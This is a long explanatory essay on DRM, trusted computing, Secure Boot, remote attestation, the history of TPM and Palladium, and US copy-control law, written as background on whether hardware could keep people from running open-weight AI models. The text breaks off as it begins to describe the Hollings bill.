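# Lessons from DRM and trusted computing for controlling what personal computers run

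## How hardware can refuse to run software

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what a buyer can do with a film, song, game or program. Trusted computing is a related set of techniques in which a chip inside a machine stores keys and records the software the machine has started, so that other people can rely on the record. Film studios, console makers, phone makers and chip makers have put one or both into consumer products since the late 1990s. Their reasons differed, but each wanted a machine in a customer's home to block something the customer might try to do with it. Some of these restrictions failed quickly and some held for years. That history bears on the newer question of whether hardware could stop people from running openly published AI models on their own computers.

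### The owner as adversary

A general-purpose computer runs any program that its user loads. The processor carries out instructions in the same way for a spreadsheet, a game or a program that copies films, so it is hard to build a computer that refuses only one kind of program. Cory Doctorow (2011) made this argument in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' congress. A legislature can ban hands-free phones from cars, he said, and what remains is still a car, but engineers do not know how to build a computer that runs everything except spreadsheets. They can build a complete computer with extra software that watches for the forbidden program and overrides the user. Doctorow opposed such devices and called the extra software "spyware", a partisan word, but his engineering point does not depend on it. A locked device still contains the whole computer, and anyone who removes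 the lock can use all of it.

Ordinary encryption protects a sender and a receiver from an eavesdropper. In DRM the receiver is also the eavesdropper, because the buyer must be able to watch the film without getting the key. Besides encrypting the film, the seller must therefore stop the buyer from saving the decrypted copy or finding the key inside the player program. Some buyers will manage it anyway, so the seller must also stop them from sharing the film, the key and the method they used.

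The owner also has physical access to the machine and unlimited time to work on it. The security engineer Ross Anderson begins the chapter *Tamper Resistance* of his textbook *Security Engineering* by observing that an attacker who can physically tamper with a computer can simply change its software. Operators protect servers with walls and alarms, and a cash machine is roughly a PC in a safe, but a games console has only its own chips to protect it.

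Some hardware can withstand prolonged attack. Anderson and his students spent about five years attacking the IBM 4758, a security module that banks used in the early 2000s, and never broke its hardware, although they did find flaws in the commands that its banking software accepted. Protection of that quality is expensive, and smartcard executives told Anderson that until about 1995 none of their customers would pay for serious security. Attacks have meanwhile become cheaper. For about a hundred dollars an hour, amateurs can now rent the ion-beam workstations that laboratories use to cut and rewire chips.

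### Four methods of control

Makers have used four broad methods to restrict a machine whose owner may resist.

- Encrypt the content and keep the key from the user. A DVD carries a scrambled film, and the key that unscrambles it sits inside the player, where the viewer is not supposed to find it.
- Run only signed software. An iPhone starts up only with system software that Apple has approved.
- Detect a forbidden workload and slow it. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that recognised cryptocurrency mining by its pattern and cut their own speed at it.
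- Let the machine run anything, but have remote services demand proof of its state. A bank may refuse a payment from a phone that cannot prove which system software it is running.

Encryption with a hidden key has a weak point, since every player must contain a working key. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2003 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees, sets out what a DRM system has to guarantee. The buyer must not be able to strip the encryption and send the file to a friend, clone the player onto another machine, disobey the licence, or separate the licence from the file. They thought it was easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film. Tying down a program only requires a check that the owner cannot alter, whereas protecting a film also requires keeping a secret. Even so, they wrote, people had broken every software copy-protection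 system deployed by then.

Code signing blocks everything except what the maker has approved in advance, so the maker never has to define a bad program. A workload detector instead permits everything except what it recognises, so people who want to run a forbidden computation can disguise it. Biddle and colleagues analysed a similar scheme, in which a detector in every PC would look for an invisible mark in copyrighted films. If the detector is software, the owner can replace it. If it is hardware, nobody can cheaply update it after the first successful evasion, and they expected it to be useless within days, although customers would keep it for years. They also noted that a device with a detector is less useful than a rival product without one, so manufacturers would be unlikely to include it unless a law made them. The owner also has the detector at home and can test disguises until one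 gets through. Their forecast only partly applies to computations, because disguising a program may slow it down, while a film still plays after its mark is removed.

### Signatures and the chain of trust

Code signing means that a device checks a cryptographic signature and runs only software approved by the holder of the signing key. The maker generates two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which stays with the maker, and a public key, which goes into every device. Before releasing a program the maker computes its hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone alters even one bit of the program, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The signature travels with the program. On arrival, the device does the following:

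1. It computes the hash of the program it has received.
2. It uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash.
3. It runs the program if they match, and otherwise stops.

The device needs no secret for any of this. An owner who reads out the public key can check signatures with it but cannot make one, which is an advantage over the hidden keys of film encryption. An attacker has to find another weakness, such as a poorly guarded private key or a bug in the checking code. Attackers can also use glitching, which means disturbing a chip's power, clock or reset signal at a chosen moment so that it skips or corrupts a step. The comparison in step 3 is an attractive target.

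An owner who can replace the program that checks software can remove the check, so at least one stage must be something the owner cannot change. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes an example. When the phone turns on, its processor runs the boot ROM, code that is written into the chip at the factory and cannot be changed afterwards. The boot ROM contains Apple's public key, which it uses to check the signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. It runs iBoot only if Apple signed it. If iBoot fails this check, the phone enters a recovery mode and the owner has to restore it from a computer over a cable. Otherwise, iBoot checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and then starts it. A sequence in which each stage checks the next before running it is called a chain of trust.

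The earlier a flaw occurs in the boot chain, the more control it gives an attacker. A kernel bug lets an attacker control the kernel and the software that runs on it, but the maker can fix it with an update. A bug in the boot ROM compromises every later stage, and no update can remove it from chips already sold. Owners use both kinds of bug to jailbreak their devices, which means removing the maker's limits on what the devices can run.

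This form of signing applies to programs. An approved program can open an unsigned photograph, document or table of numbers, unless the maker extends the check to data.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a device uses a key held in its hardware to prove to a distant server what software it is running. The early steps resemble the chain of trust, except that each stage records the next one and need not block it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference design that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023, describes a machine whose read-only start-up code measures the bootloader, typically by hashing it. The bootloader then measures the kernel. Many PCs keep these measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or piece of firmware that stores keys and records what software started.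 The TPM does not take the measurements itself, so other components have to send them to it.

Suppose that a bank wants to see the record before it accepts a payment. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The bank's side sends the phone a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. Protected hardware in the phone combines the challenge with the recorded measurements and signs the bundle with its attestation key.
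3. A verifier, which may be the bank or another company, checks the signature. It confirms that the random number is the one just sent, which rules out the replay of an old answer, and compares the measurements with a list of known good values.
4. The verifier issues a verdict, and the bank decides whether to go ahead.

The owner can still install any software but loses access to services as a result, so attestation constrains only people who need something from the remote service. Birkholz and colleagues describe a case close to controlling AI, in which a manufacturer ships a device with an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the key only after the device passes attestation, so that even the customer never sees the model. This works because the manufacturer still has something to withhold, which is no longer true once a developer has published a model's weights.

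Attestation has the same weakness as film encryption, because it relies on a secret kept in a device that the adversary holds. Anyone who extracts the attestation key can sign false measurements, so in many cases the device's owner must not be able to read or alter it, as Birkholz and colleagues note. They also point out that software can change immediately after it is measured, and that attestation reveals a good deal about the device and possibly about its user.

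### Revocation, and breaks that travel

Every scheme that relies on secrets needs a way to respond when one leaks. Revocation means withdrawing trust from a leaked key or compromised device so that it no longer works with later content or services. The maker first has to learn which key has leaked, perhaps by examining a pirate product. It then adds the key to a list that servers or other devices check, or encrypts new releases so that the key can't decrypt them. Honest customers whose devices use the same key need a replacement, or their devices stop working too.

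Pay-television companies used a form of revocation in the 1990s. According to Anderson, they stored spare keys or algorithms in unused memory on each subscriber's card. When forged cards appeared on the market, the company broadcast a command that switched the genuine cards to the spares, and the forgers' customers lost service until the forgers repeated the attack. This worked only if the command reached the card, and for some early systems pirates sold a device that sat between the card and the decoder and discarded the company's cancellation messages. Revocation also cannot protect a film that someone has already decrypted.

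The damage one break does to the maker depends on how widely others can reuse it. "Break once, run everywhere" describes a break that one person finds and everyone else can then use with almost no effort. Biddle and colleagues wrote of "break-once, break everywhere", and called a system weak in this respect if knowledge gained from one player opens the others. Their example of a weak system was the DVD, because the code that defeated its encryption spread over websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts despite a United States law against it. Pay-television smartcards often shared a universal key, Anderson notes, so a single compromised card let a forger make any number of copies, while a thief who breaks a bank smartcard can loot one account.

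One person who decrypts a film can hand out a copy that plays on any ordinary computer, without anyone else having to break the encryption. Biddle and colleagues accordingly assumed that a small fraction of users would always extract popular content, and that this would be enough for copies to spread. A lock on what a machine runs, by contrast, has to be removed from each machine separately. The break can still spread if a download removes it, but if each owner has to open the case and solder, many will probably leave the lock alone.

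### What running an open-weight model involves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. People can run the model on their own equipment and modify it as they wish (Fortune, 2026). The weights are numbers adjusted during training and stored in one or a few files. An ordinary program reads them and performs inference, which means running the trained model to get outputs. The program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by a table of weights, applies some simple operations to the result, and repeats this through many layers until it has a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which graphics cards also perform for games and scientific simulations.

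The main thing the owner needs is, in the words of a post on the blog of Hellas, "lots of fast memory". The amount follows from a short calculation:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs about 200 GB for its weights. Developers and hobbyists shrink models by rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantisation), which lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits each, the weights need about 50 GB. Practical 4-bit formats average closer to 5 bits, so the model needs about 62 GB, plus some working memory for the program. Consumer graphics cards have at most 32 GB, but Hellas lists three small desktop machines with 128 GB, priced from $2,499 to $4,699.

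Speed depends on how fast the machine can read that memory, because the program must fetch every weight it uses for each token. One machine on the Hellas list moves 256 GB a second, so a 17 GB model can produce at most 256 ÷ 17, or about 15, tokens a second. The measured speed was about 9. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which raises the maximum speed without shrinking the file.

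Qwen4-35B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released on 4 December 2026, is of this kind. It has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. By the formula, it needs 17.5 GB at 4 bits or about 22 GB at 5. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported that a quantised version runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB (*阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑*, 2026). On the day of release, RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026), which collects speed measurements from home machines, already had results from 29 Mac configurations, including a 32 GB MacBook Pro with an M1 Max chip, a laptop Apple introduced in 2021.

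Running the largest open models still costs more than most households would spend. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB each, according to Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*. Four machines with 256 GB each would also work, and Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) put their cost at roughly $38,000. Smaller models can be easy to set up. Kevin Lewis (2026) reported in *My local model setup on an M4 Pro Mac mini* that he needed about 30 minutes to set up his home server, whose main model is an earlier 35-billion-parameter Qwen. He considered it an advantage that the model works offline.

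That independence also worries people who fear misuse. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* (2026) described a series of incidents that had raised concern about the cybersecurity risks of open-weight models, and some proposals would address those risks in the chip itself. The closest evidence on whether hardware could stop people from running such models on their own machines is what happened when companies and governments tried to keep owners from copying films, playing unapproved games and mining cryptocurrency.

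## Palladium and the Trusted Platform Module, 1999 to 2026

The security chip in today's PCs came out of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded on 11 October 1999 to write a common specification for PC security hardware. In their announcement, *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (Business Wire, 1999), the companies argued that online trade between businesses needed safer PCs. They also promised that a computer's owner would keep "complete control over information" held on it.

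The alliance soon attracted suspicion. By April 2000 it had about 70 members, and companies had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn more about its plans, according to The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000). The alliance had released version 1.0 of its specification by the end of January 2001, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001). In April 2003 Intel, AMD, Microsoft, IBM and HP set up a successor, the Trusted Computing Group, and invited the alliance's roughly 200 members to join, Tech Monitor reported. The Group still maintains the TPM specification.

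Microsoft was meanwhile working on a more ambitious project, code-named Palladium, which *Newsweek* revealed in June 2002 in Levy's *The Big Secret*. In a question-and-answer page published on 1 July (Microsoft, 2002), the project's manager, John Manferdelli, said it began about four years earlier, when a few employees trying to protect online films from copying came to think that their design for a new kind of PC had much wider uses. He offered no release date. In January 2003 Microsoft dropped the code name and renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB).

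### Sealing a file to a software state

The TPM keeps its record of what software started in a few special memory slots, the Platform Configuration Registers. Programs cannot write a value of their choice into these registers. They can only extend them, by the following rule:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

The registers return to a fixed starting value when the machine restarts. Each register's value therefore depends on every measurement added to it since start-up and on their order, so a program that loads late cannot erase the record of an earlier one.

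Sealing ties a secret to such a value. *A Trusted Open Platform*, a 2003 Microsoft paper by England, Lampson and colleagues on the design of NGSCB, describes the general operation. The sealing program names the software that may read the secret, and the platform encrypts the secret together with that name, using a key that stays on the machine. When a program asks to unseal the secret, the platform first checks that nobody has altered the encrypted package, then returns an error if the program does not match the name inside.

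A toy machine makes this concrete. Suppose its register holds a number from 0 to 96 and, in place of a real hash, it multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new measurement and keeps the remainder after division by 97. (A real hash is far longer, and nobody can work backwards from it.) The firmware measures 12, the bootloader 30 and the operating system's kernel 45. Start-up goes like this:

1. Firmware: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12.
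2. Bootloader: 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves 17.
3. Kernel: 7 × 17 + 45 = 164, which leaves 67.

The owner encrypts her tax records with a random key and has the TPM seal that key to the value 67. The next day the same software starts, the register reaches 67 again, and the file opens. Then a virus changes the bootloader, which now measures 31. The register goes from 12 to 18 and ends at 74, which doesn't match 67, so the TPM does not release the key. If a thief moves the disk to another computer, the file won't open there either, because that computer's TPM has a different key of its own.

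The TPM did not stop the altered bootloader from running, and the owner has a working computer that cannot open one file. A legitimate update would cause the same trouble, since a new kernel that measures 46 gives a final value of 68. England and colleagues proposed that the old kernel carry the software maker's public key. When a signed statement arrives with the new kernel's hash, the old kernel reseals its secrets to that hash before the machine restarts. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, also gives the owner a long recovery key to type in when the measurements no longer match.

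That recovery key makes sealing a protection for the owner. If a film studio seals a key to its approved player and gives the buyer no recovery key, the same mechanism works against the buyer.

For attestation, the TPM signs the contents of the same registers. A permanent key could identify a machine across websites, so the alliance and Microsoft both planned for intermediaries that would vouch for a computer without identifying it.

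### Palladium's protected side

Microsoft's engineers thought that ordinary Windows was too large to secure. It had tens of millions of lines of code, much of it drivers from outside companies, and one error anywhere could expose everything. England and colleagues proposed to leave Windows alone and run a second, much smaller system beside it. A thin layer of software, the machine monitor, would separate Windows and its applications from a small kernel that Microsoft called the nexus. The nexus would host protected programs, called agents, whose memory Windows could not read. An agent could keep its secrets in sealed storage and prove its identity to a remote server. Microsoft also wanted protected paths from the keyboard and to the screen, so that spying software could not record a password. The design required changes to processors and chipsets as well as a security chip.

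Palladium would not have restricted which programs a PC could run. England and colleagues made it a commercial requirement that any software should run without permission from a central authority. The system would only identify a program before deciding which secrets it could have. They did not require the hardware to resist physical tampering, because most attacks on users came through software. They expected owners or thieves to break into some machines, and accepted that some buyers would copy protected films, as several of them had argued in the paper with Biddle. But Manferdelli claimed that secrets extracted from one PC would be of no use against others.

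### The argument over who would control the PC

Ross Anderson became Palladium's best-known critic. He posted the first version of his *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) on 26 June 2002, within days of the *Newsweek* story, and expanded it over the following year. In the August 2003 version, *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he argued that the technology would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it.

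Anderson made three main predictions. The first was remote censorship. Applications would download lists of banned files, at first to delete pirated songs, and courts and governments would then use the lists against libels, leaked documents and dissident leaflets. The second was lock-in, which he illustrated with a law firm that holds protected documents from a thousand clients and wants to leave Microsoft Office. At the time, the firm could convert its files. Under the new system it would need a signed certificate from each client, so it would stay and Microsoft could raise the price. The third was that owners would lose the practical ability to refuse the system. They could switch it off, but then they could not open their files or reach their bank accounts, and by 2008 switching it off might be "simply intolerable".

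Anderson (2002), in *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, wrote that the alliance's chip "takes charge" at start-up, checks components against an approved list and looks for pirated software even when the owner has turned it off. David Safford, a researcher at IBM, replied in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) that the chip executes nothing. It receives requests and returns answers, and the specification contained no approved list and no list of revoked serial numbers. Safford stressed that he spoke for himself and defended only the chip, leaving Palladium and DRM to "defend themselves". He thought DRM was "stupid", but argued that condemning the chip because someone could build DRM on it was like banning encryption because terrorists could use it.

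His best evidence was about the hardware. A DRM chip has to withstand attacks by its owner, but the alliance's security goals did not include resistance to physical attack. IBM's version came on a small board that the owner could unplug. IBM had also never recorded the identifying keys that a chip needs to prove to a stranger that it is genuine, because no customer had asked it to.

Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson's next version described it as a "passive monitoring component". But most of Anderson's case still held. He now placed the checks in Microsoft's nexus and in the applications, and his argument about lock-in had never depended on the chip blocking software, only on sealed files, attestation and a software company with market power. The remaining disagreement was about what companies would do with the chip, which a specification could not settle.

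Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took a middle position. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he divided Microsoft's design into four parts: isolated memory, protected input and output, sealed storage and remote attestation. He thought all four could improve security. He also corrected some critics by pointing out that nothing in the specifications prevented a computer from running any particular program. He objected to attestation as then designed because it treated a change the owner made on purpose the same way as one made by a virus.

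Schoen's example was the web browser. Microsoft's MSN site had briefly turned away people who used rival browsers, and they got in by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would defeat that workaround. The chip's developers answered that attestation is voluntary, and Schoen replied that the choice means little if everyone an owner deals with requires it.

Schoen proposed a change called Owner Override, which would let an owner who was physically at the machine tell the TPM to sign register values of her choice in place of the real ones. A virus could not do this, so a bank could still detect tampering that the owner did not know about, but no outsider could use attestation to dictate what software she ran. Schoen acknowledged that attestation would no longer be reliable when a remote computer's owner was not trusted, so it could not be used to stop cheating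 in online games. His *Linux Journal* column, *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, reported that the Trusted Computing Group's members had so far resisted the idea. Lawyers' alternative was to regulate the misuse of attestation and leave the technology unchanged. A reply to Schoen published by Stanford CIS (2003) compared the two approaches and favored neither.

### What Microsoft shipped

In May 2003 NGSCB was planned as a major feature of Longhorn, the next version of Windows (Bekker 2003, *Palladium on Display at WinHEC*). A year later CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* quoted Mario Juarez, a Microsoft product manager, as saying that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their applications for it. The next day Juarez told eWeek that the project was "alive and kicking" (*Microsoft*, 2004). By 2005 only what IT World Canada called a "sliver"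 of it remained in Longhorn.

The bad publicity may have hurt Palladium, but the reason Microsoft gave was that software companies had to write agents specially for the nexus and saw too little benefit in doing so. Anderson, by contrast, had expected them to hurry to adopt a tool for locking in customers.

The part of Palladium that shipped first was mainly BitLocker, which arrived with Windows Vista in January 2007 and tied the disk's encryption key to the machine's start-up state. Much of the rest of the design came back quietly. Since 2015, Windows 10 has been able to guard passwords with a small secure kernel that runs beside the ordinary one, with a layer of software separating the two. This protection needs no cooperation from application developers.

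TPMs spread because business customers wanted disk encryption and Microsoft set rules for PC makers. From July 2016, Microsoft required TPM 2.0 in new models sold with Windows 10. Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires it too, which excluded many working PCs from the upgrade. By then Intel and AMD had built the TPM's functions into their processors, as Anderson had predicted in 2002. Yet a Windows 11 PC will ordinarily run a program from any developer, including the programs that run open-weight models. Windows may warn about an unfamiliar download, and it requires signatures on drivers that run inside its kernel, but neither check uses the TPM.

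### Secure Boot and the locked Windows tablets

Secure Boot blocks software, which critics had wrongly said the TPM did. A PC's firmware holds one list of public keys and hashes that it accepts and another of those it rejects. It checks a bootloader's signature before starting it, and does not run the bootloader if the signature is missing or on the rejected list. The top-level key, called the platform key, belongs to the PC's maker and authorises changes to the other keys and the lists.

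In 2012 Microsoft made Secure Boot a condition of its Windows 8 certification programme. Linux users feared they would no longer be able to install their operating system. But Microsoft required ordinary PCs with Intel or AMD processors to have a setting that let a person at the machine turn Secure Boot off, and it agreed to sign a small bootloader that the main Linux distributions could use. With Windows 10, Microsoft made the off switch optional for manufacturers, though most PCs still have one. Owners' freedom to choose what their PCs run therefore depends on a commercial policy that Microsoft has already weakened once.

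On tablets with Arm processors, by contrast, Microsoft did not let owners turn off Secure Boot. These tablets ran Windows RT, which went on sale in October 2012 with the Surface RT. They could run desktop programs only from Microsoft, and other software had to come through Microsoft's store. In January 2013 a programmer known as clrokr showed that the limit on desktop programs depended on a value in the kernel's memory, which a kernel bug allowed him to change. Secure Boot still protected the start-up sequence, so owners had to repeat the change after every restart.

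Few people had reason to use the Windows RT jailbreak. The tablets could not run existing Windows programs, which were compiled for Intel chips, and they sold poorly. In July 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million on unsold stock and related costs, and within two years it had stopped making them. Its later Windows machines with Arm processors run ordinary desktop programs. Windows RT is the only case in which Microsoft applied a phone's software restrictions to a device that looked like a PC, and it failed commercially before the jailbreak had much chance to matter.

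### How people have broken TPMs and Secure Boot

Researchers have opened TPMs in several ways, and the effort needed has varied enormously.

- **Opening the chip.** In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he could read the secrets inside an Infineon TPM. He had dissolved the packaging and tapped the circuits with fine needles, and the work took him months.
- **Weak keys.** In October 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed that Infineon's chips had picked the prime numbers for their encryption keys from too small a set. An attacker could compute a private key from the public one, at an estimated cost of $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing for a common key size.
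- **Timing.** In November 2019 Moghimi and colleagues recovered signing keys from Intel's built-in TPM and from an STMicroelectronics chip by measuring how long signatures took. On the Intel version it took between 4 and 20 minutes.
- **Listening to the wires.** In 2019 Denis Andzakovic read a BitLocker key as it passed from a separate TPM to the processor. In February 2024 another researcher did it to an older laptop in 43 seconds with a circuit board that cost less than $10.
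- **Glitching.** In 2023 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin disturbed the voltage of AMD processors and extracted the complete internal state of the built-in TPM, which took two to three hours with the machine.

Anderson had predicted attacks like these wire-reading ones, in which people take unencrypted data from the link between chip and processor. Safford had answered that private keys never leave the chip unencrypted. That remains true of the TPM's own private keys, but a sealed secret must leave the chip to be used, and in these laptops it crossed the link unencrypted.

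Most Secure Boot failures have involved legitimately signed files. In August 2016 two researchers published a signed Microsoft debugging policy that switched off signature checks, even on Windows RT tablets, where owners could not turn them off. In July 2020 the security company Eclypsium described a bug in the bootloader that most Linux systems use, which let an attacker run unsigned code even though the bootloader's own signature was valid. In March 2023 the security company ESET analysed BlackLotus, malware that had been on sale for $5,000 and worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Microsoft had fixed the flaw it relied on more than a year earlier, but had not added the flawed bootloaders to Secure Boot's list of rejected software, so the malware could install its own copy of one. Microsoft was slow to revoke them because revoking a bootloader also stops old recovery disks and backups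 from starting.

Leaked keys are worse, since there is no bug to fix. In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that more than 200 models from makers including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro had shipped with a test platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of the key had been exposed in a public code repository in 2022. Anyone who had it and had already gained control of one of these PCs could change the list of accepted software and install malware beneath Windows. Each manufacturer had to issue new firmware to fix the problem.

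The owner of an ordinary PC can turn Secure Boot off without exploiting a flaw, so most of these breaks mainly help people attacking the owner. They matter to others when a remote service relies on the result of the boot check.

### Games that require attestation

Online games are the PC services that have come to rely on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Some cheating programs load before Windows or are disguised as drivers, so the game cannot detect them. Secure Boot makes this harder. The TPM's record gives the publisher evidence of how the machine started, and its permanent key lets the publisher ban a computer as well as an account. In 2021 Riot Games began requiring both Secure Boot and a TPM to play its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11. The two largest shooter series followed in 2025, with Electronic Arts' *Battlefield 6* in October and Activision's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* in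 November. Activision's check runs on a remote server, so a modified game on the player's PC cannot simply report that it passed.

The publishers' figures are hard to interpret, because each company could count only the cheats it detected and neither ran a comparison without the hardware checks. Electronic Arts counted more than 330,000 blocked attempts to cheat or tamper in the first two days of its August 2025 test, while players filed over 100,000 reports of suspected cheats in the same period. The company said Secure Boot was no "silver bullet". Activision said it caught 97% of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first sign-in during its own test. Some cheaters have moved to a second computer, connected by an expansion card that reads the game's memory directly. In December 2025 Riot disclosed that motherboards from several large makers had failed to switch on their defence against such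 cards early enough during start-up, although their settings showed it as active.

Owners can still turn Secure Boot off, but then they cannot play these two games. Linux users cannot play them either. For these customers, Anderson's prediction about what people would lose by refusing trusted computing has come true, about 17 years later than he predicted and for entertainment rather than bank accounts.

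Anderson's other predictions have been less accurate. No court or government is known to have used TPMs to delete documents from people's PCs. Remote deletion did happen in July 2009, when Amazon removed copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles after a rights dispute, but the Kindle was a closed device under Amazon's control and the deletion needed no TPM. Record companies abandoned copy protection on downloads, and Apple's music store had dropped it by 2009. Microsoft's Office formats became published standards that rival programs can read. Software did move towards rental, as Anderson predicted, but vendors enforce it mainly through online accounts.

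Safford's description of the chip has held up too, since a TPM in 2026 still doesn't block anything. His distinction between the chip and its uses looks weaker, because popular games now require the signed record that few of IBM's customers wanted in 2002. Film protection on PCs has largely relied on graphics chips and, for a time, a protected area of Intel's processors, rather than the TPM.

Schoen correctly identified attestation as the part of the design that would cause trouble. The Trusted Computing Group never adopted his proposal, Owner Override, and publishers now use attestation to stop cheating in games, one of several uses he had conceded Owner Override would rule out. His fears about the web did not come true. In 2023 Google proposed letting sites check the integrity of a visitor's browser and device, but it dropped the plan that November after browser makers and developers objected.

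## United States attempts to require copy control by law

PC makers had commercial reasons to add the TPM, but none to build machines that refuse to copy films. Film studios therefore asked the United States government to make copy control compulsory. Congress did so once, for video recorders, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A much broader bill failed in 2002, and in 2005 a court struck down a rule for television receivers.

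### What section 1201 bans

The relevant part of the DMCA is section 1201 of the copyright code, which mostly protects locks that companies have chosen to install. The text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, contains two main bans:

- Nobody may circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting a film without the copyright owner's authority.
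- Nobody may make, import, sell or give away a tool for circumvention. The ban applies if the maker designed the tool mainly for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose.

Section 1201's ban on tools is wider than its ban on circumvention, because it also covers tools that defeat locks that control only copying. Someone who removes such a lock from a film she can already watch does not violate section 1201, but whoever supplied the tool does.

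Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, injured companies can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or circumvention device. Anyone who breaks the law wilfully for profit risks up to five years in prison for a first offence. The law has permanent exceptions for encryption research, for security testing with the owner's permission, and for reverse engineering that makes one program work with another.

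Section 1201 otherwise does not require electronics and computer companies to make products that respond to any particular protection measure. A company may therefore sell a PC that ignores a copy-control mark, provided the PC is not a circumvention tool.

Congress made an exception for analogue video recorders. A recorder sets its recording level from reference pulses in a part of the signal that viewers never see. Film companies put false pulses on their tapes, which made the recorder set the wrong level and produce a dim, unstable copy, while the original played normally. Some recorders did not react to the pulses. From April 2000, any new VHS recorder that a company sold in the United States had to either block recording of such a signal or make a visibly degraded copy.

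The rule was narrow, listing recorders by tape format and exempting professional machines. Beta recorders, which few shops still sold, were covered only if sales reached 1,000 in a year. In return, copyright owners could not use the false pulses to stop people recording free broadcasts. Congress could write such a short rule because the technology already existed and a video recorder does only one job.

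### The three-yearly exemptions

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, may exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention. Applicants must show that the ban will more likely than not prevent lawful uses over the next three years. An exemption expires unless someone asks to renew it. An exemption that let disabled players use alternative game controls lapsed in 2024 because nobody petitioned to renew it (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

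Phone jailbreaking has been exempt from the DMCA since July 2010, as long as the owner does it to run lawfully obtained software. Apple did not have to help owners jailbreak or stop trying to prevent it, according to Engadget's *Library of Congress adds DMCA exception for jailbreaking or rooting your phone* (2010). In 2012 the Librarian of Congress refused a similar exemption for games consoles. The law firm Pillsbury reported that opponents had given compelling evidence that an exemption would stop consoles being a secure platform for selling legitimate games. A request to cover almost every personal computing device also failed that year. Tablets gained an exemption in 2015, but e-book readers and handheld games machines did not, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office issues DMCA exemptions for automotive software, jailbreaking smart TVs* (2015).

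The Librarian can also narrow an exemption after granting it. In 2006 and 2010, the Librarian allowed owners to unlock phones for use on another network, then narrowed that permission in 2012. Congress intervened, and a notice in the Federal Register (2014) restored the broader permission.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* lists 22 exempt classes under the 2024 rule, which remains in force until October 2027. They include jailbreaking phones, tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers. Console owners may circumvent a lock only to repair or replace the optical drive, and must then restore the protection. No class lets owners of desktop PCs or consoles remove a lock simply to run software of their choice. PC owners have had little need for such an exemption, because most can turn Secure Boot off.

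In the same rulemaking, the Office refused an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. It took no position on the research itself and said the request fell outside section 1201, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

In the next round, now under way, the Register announced in October 2026 that she intended to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption had drawn serious opposition and must go through the full procedure again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets comment deadlines through March 2027, and renewed exemptions would last until October 2030.

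None of these exemptions applies to the ban on tools. An owner may lawfully jailbreak her phone, but a company that sells her a tool for doing so cannot use her exemption as a defence.

### The Hollings bill

The film studios wanted copy controls built into every device that could copy a film. Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, held a hearing on 28 February 2002. Michael Eisner of Disney and Peter Chernin of News Corporation pressed for a government standard, and Leslie Vadasz of Intel opposed one. On 21 March Hollings introduced his bill with five co-sponsors.

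The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002) would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" that did not contain and use approved security technology. The definition covered any hardware or software that reproduced copyrighted works in digital form, turned them into images or sound, or retrieved them and passed them on. Every PC does all three, and the definition also covered much ordinary software, such as web browsers and file-copying programs.

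The bill would have worked as follows:

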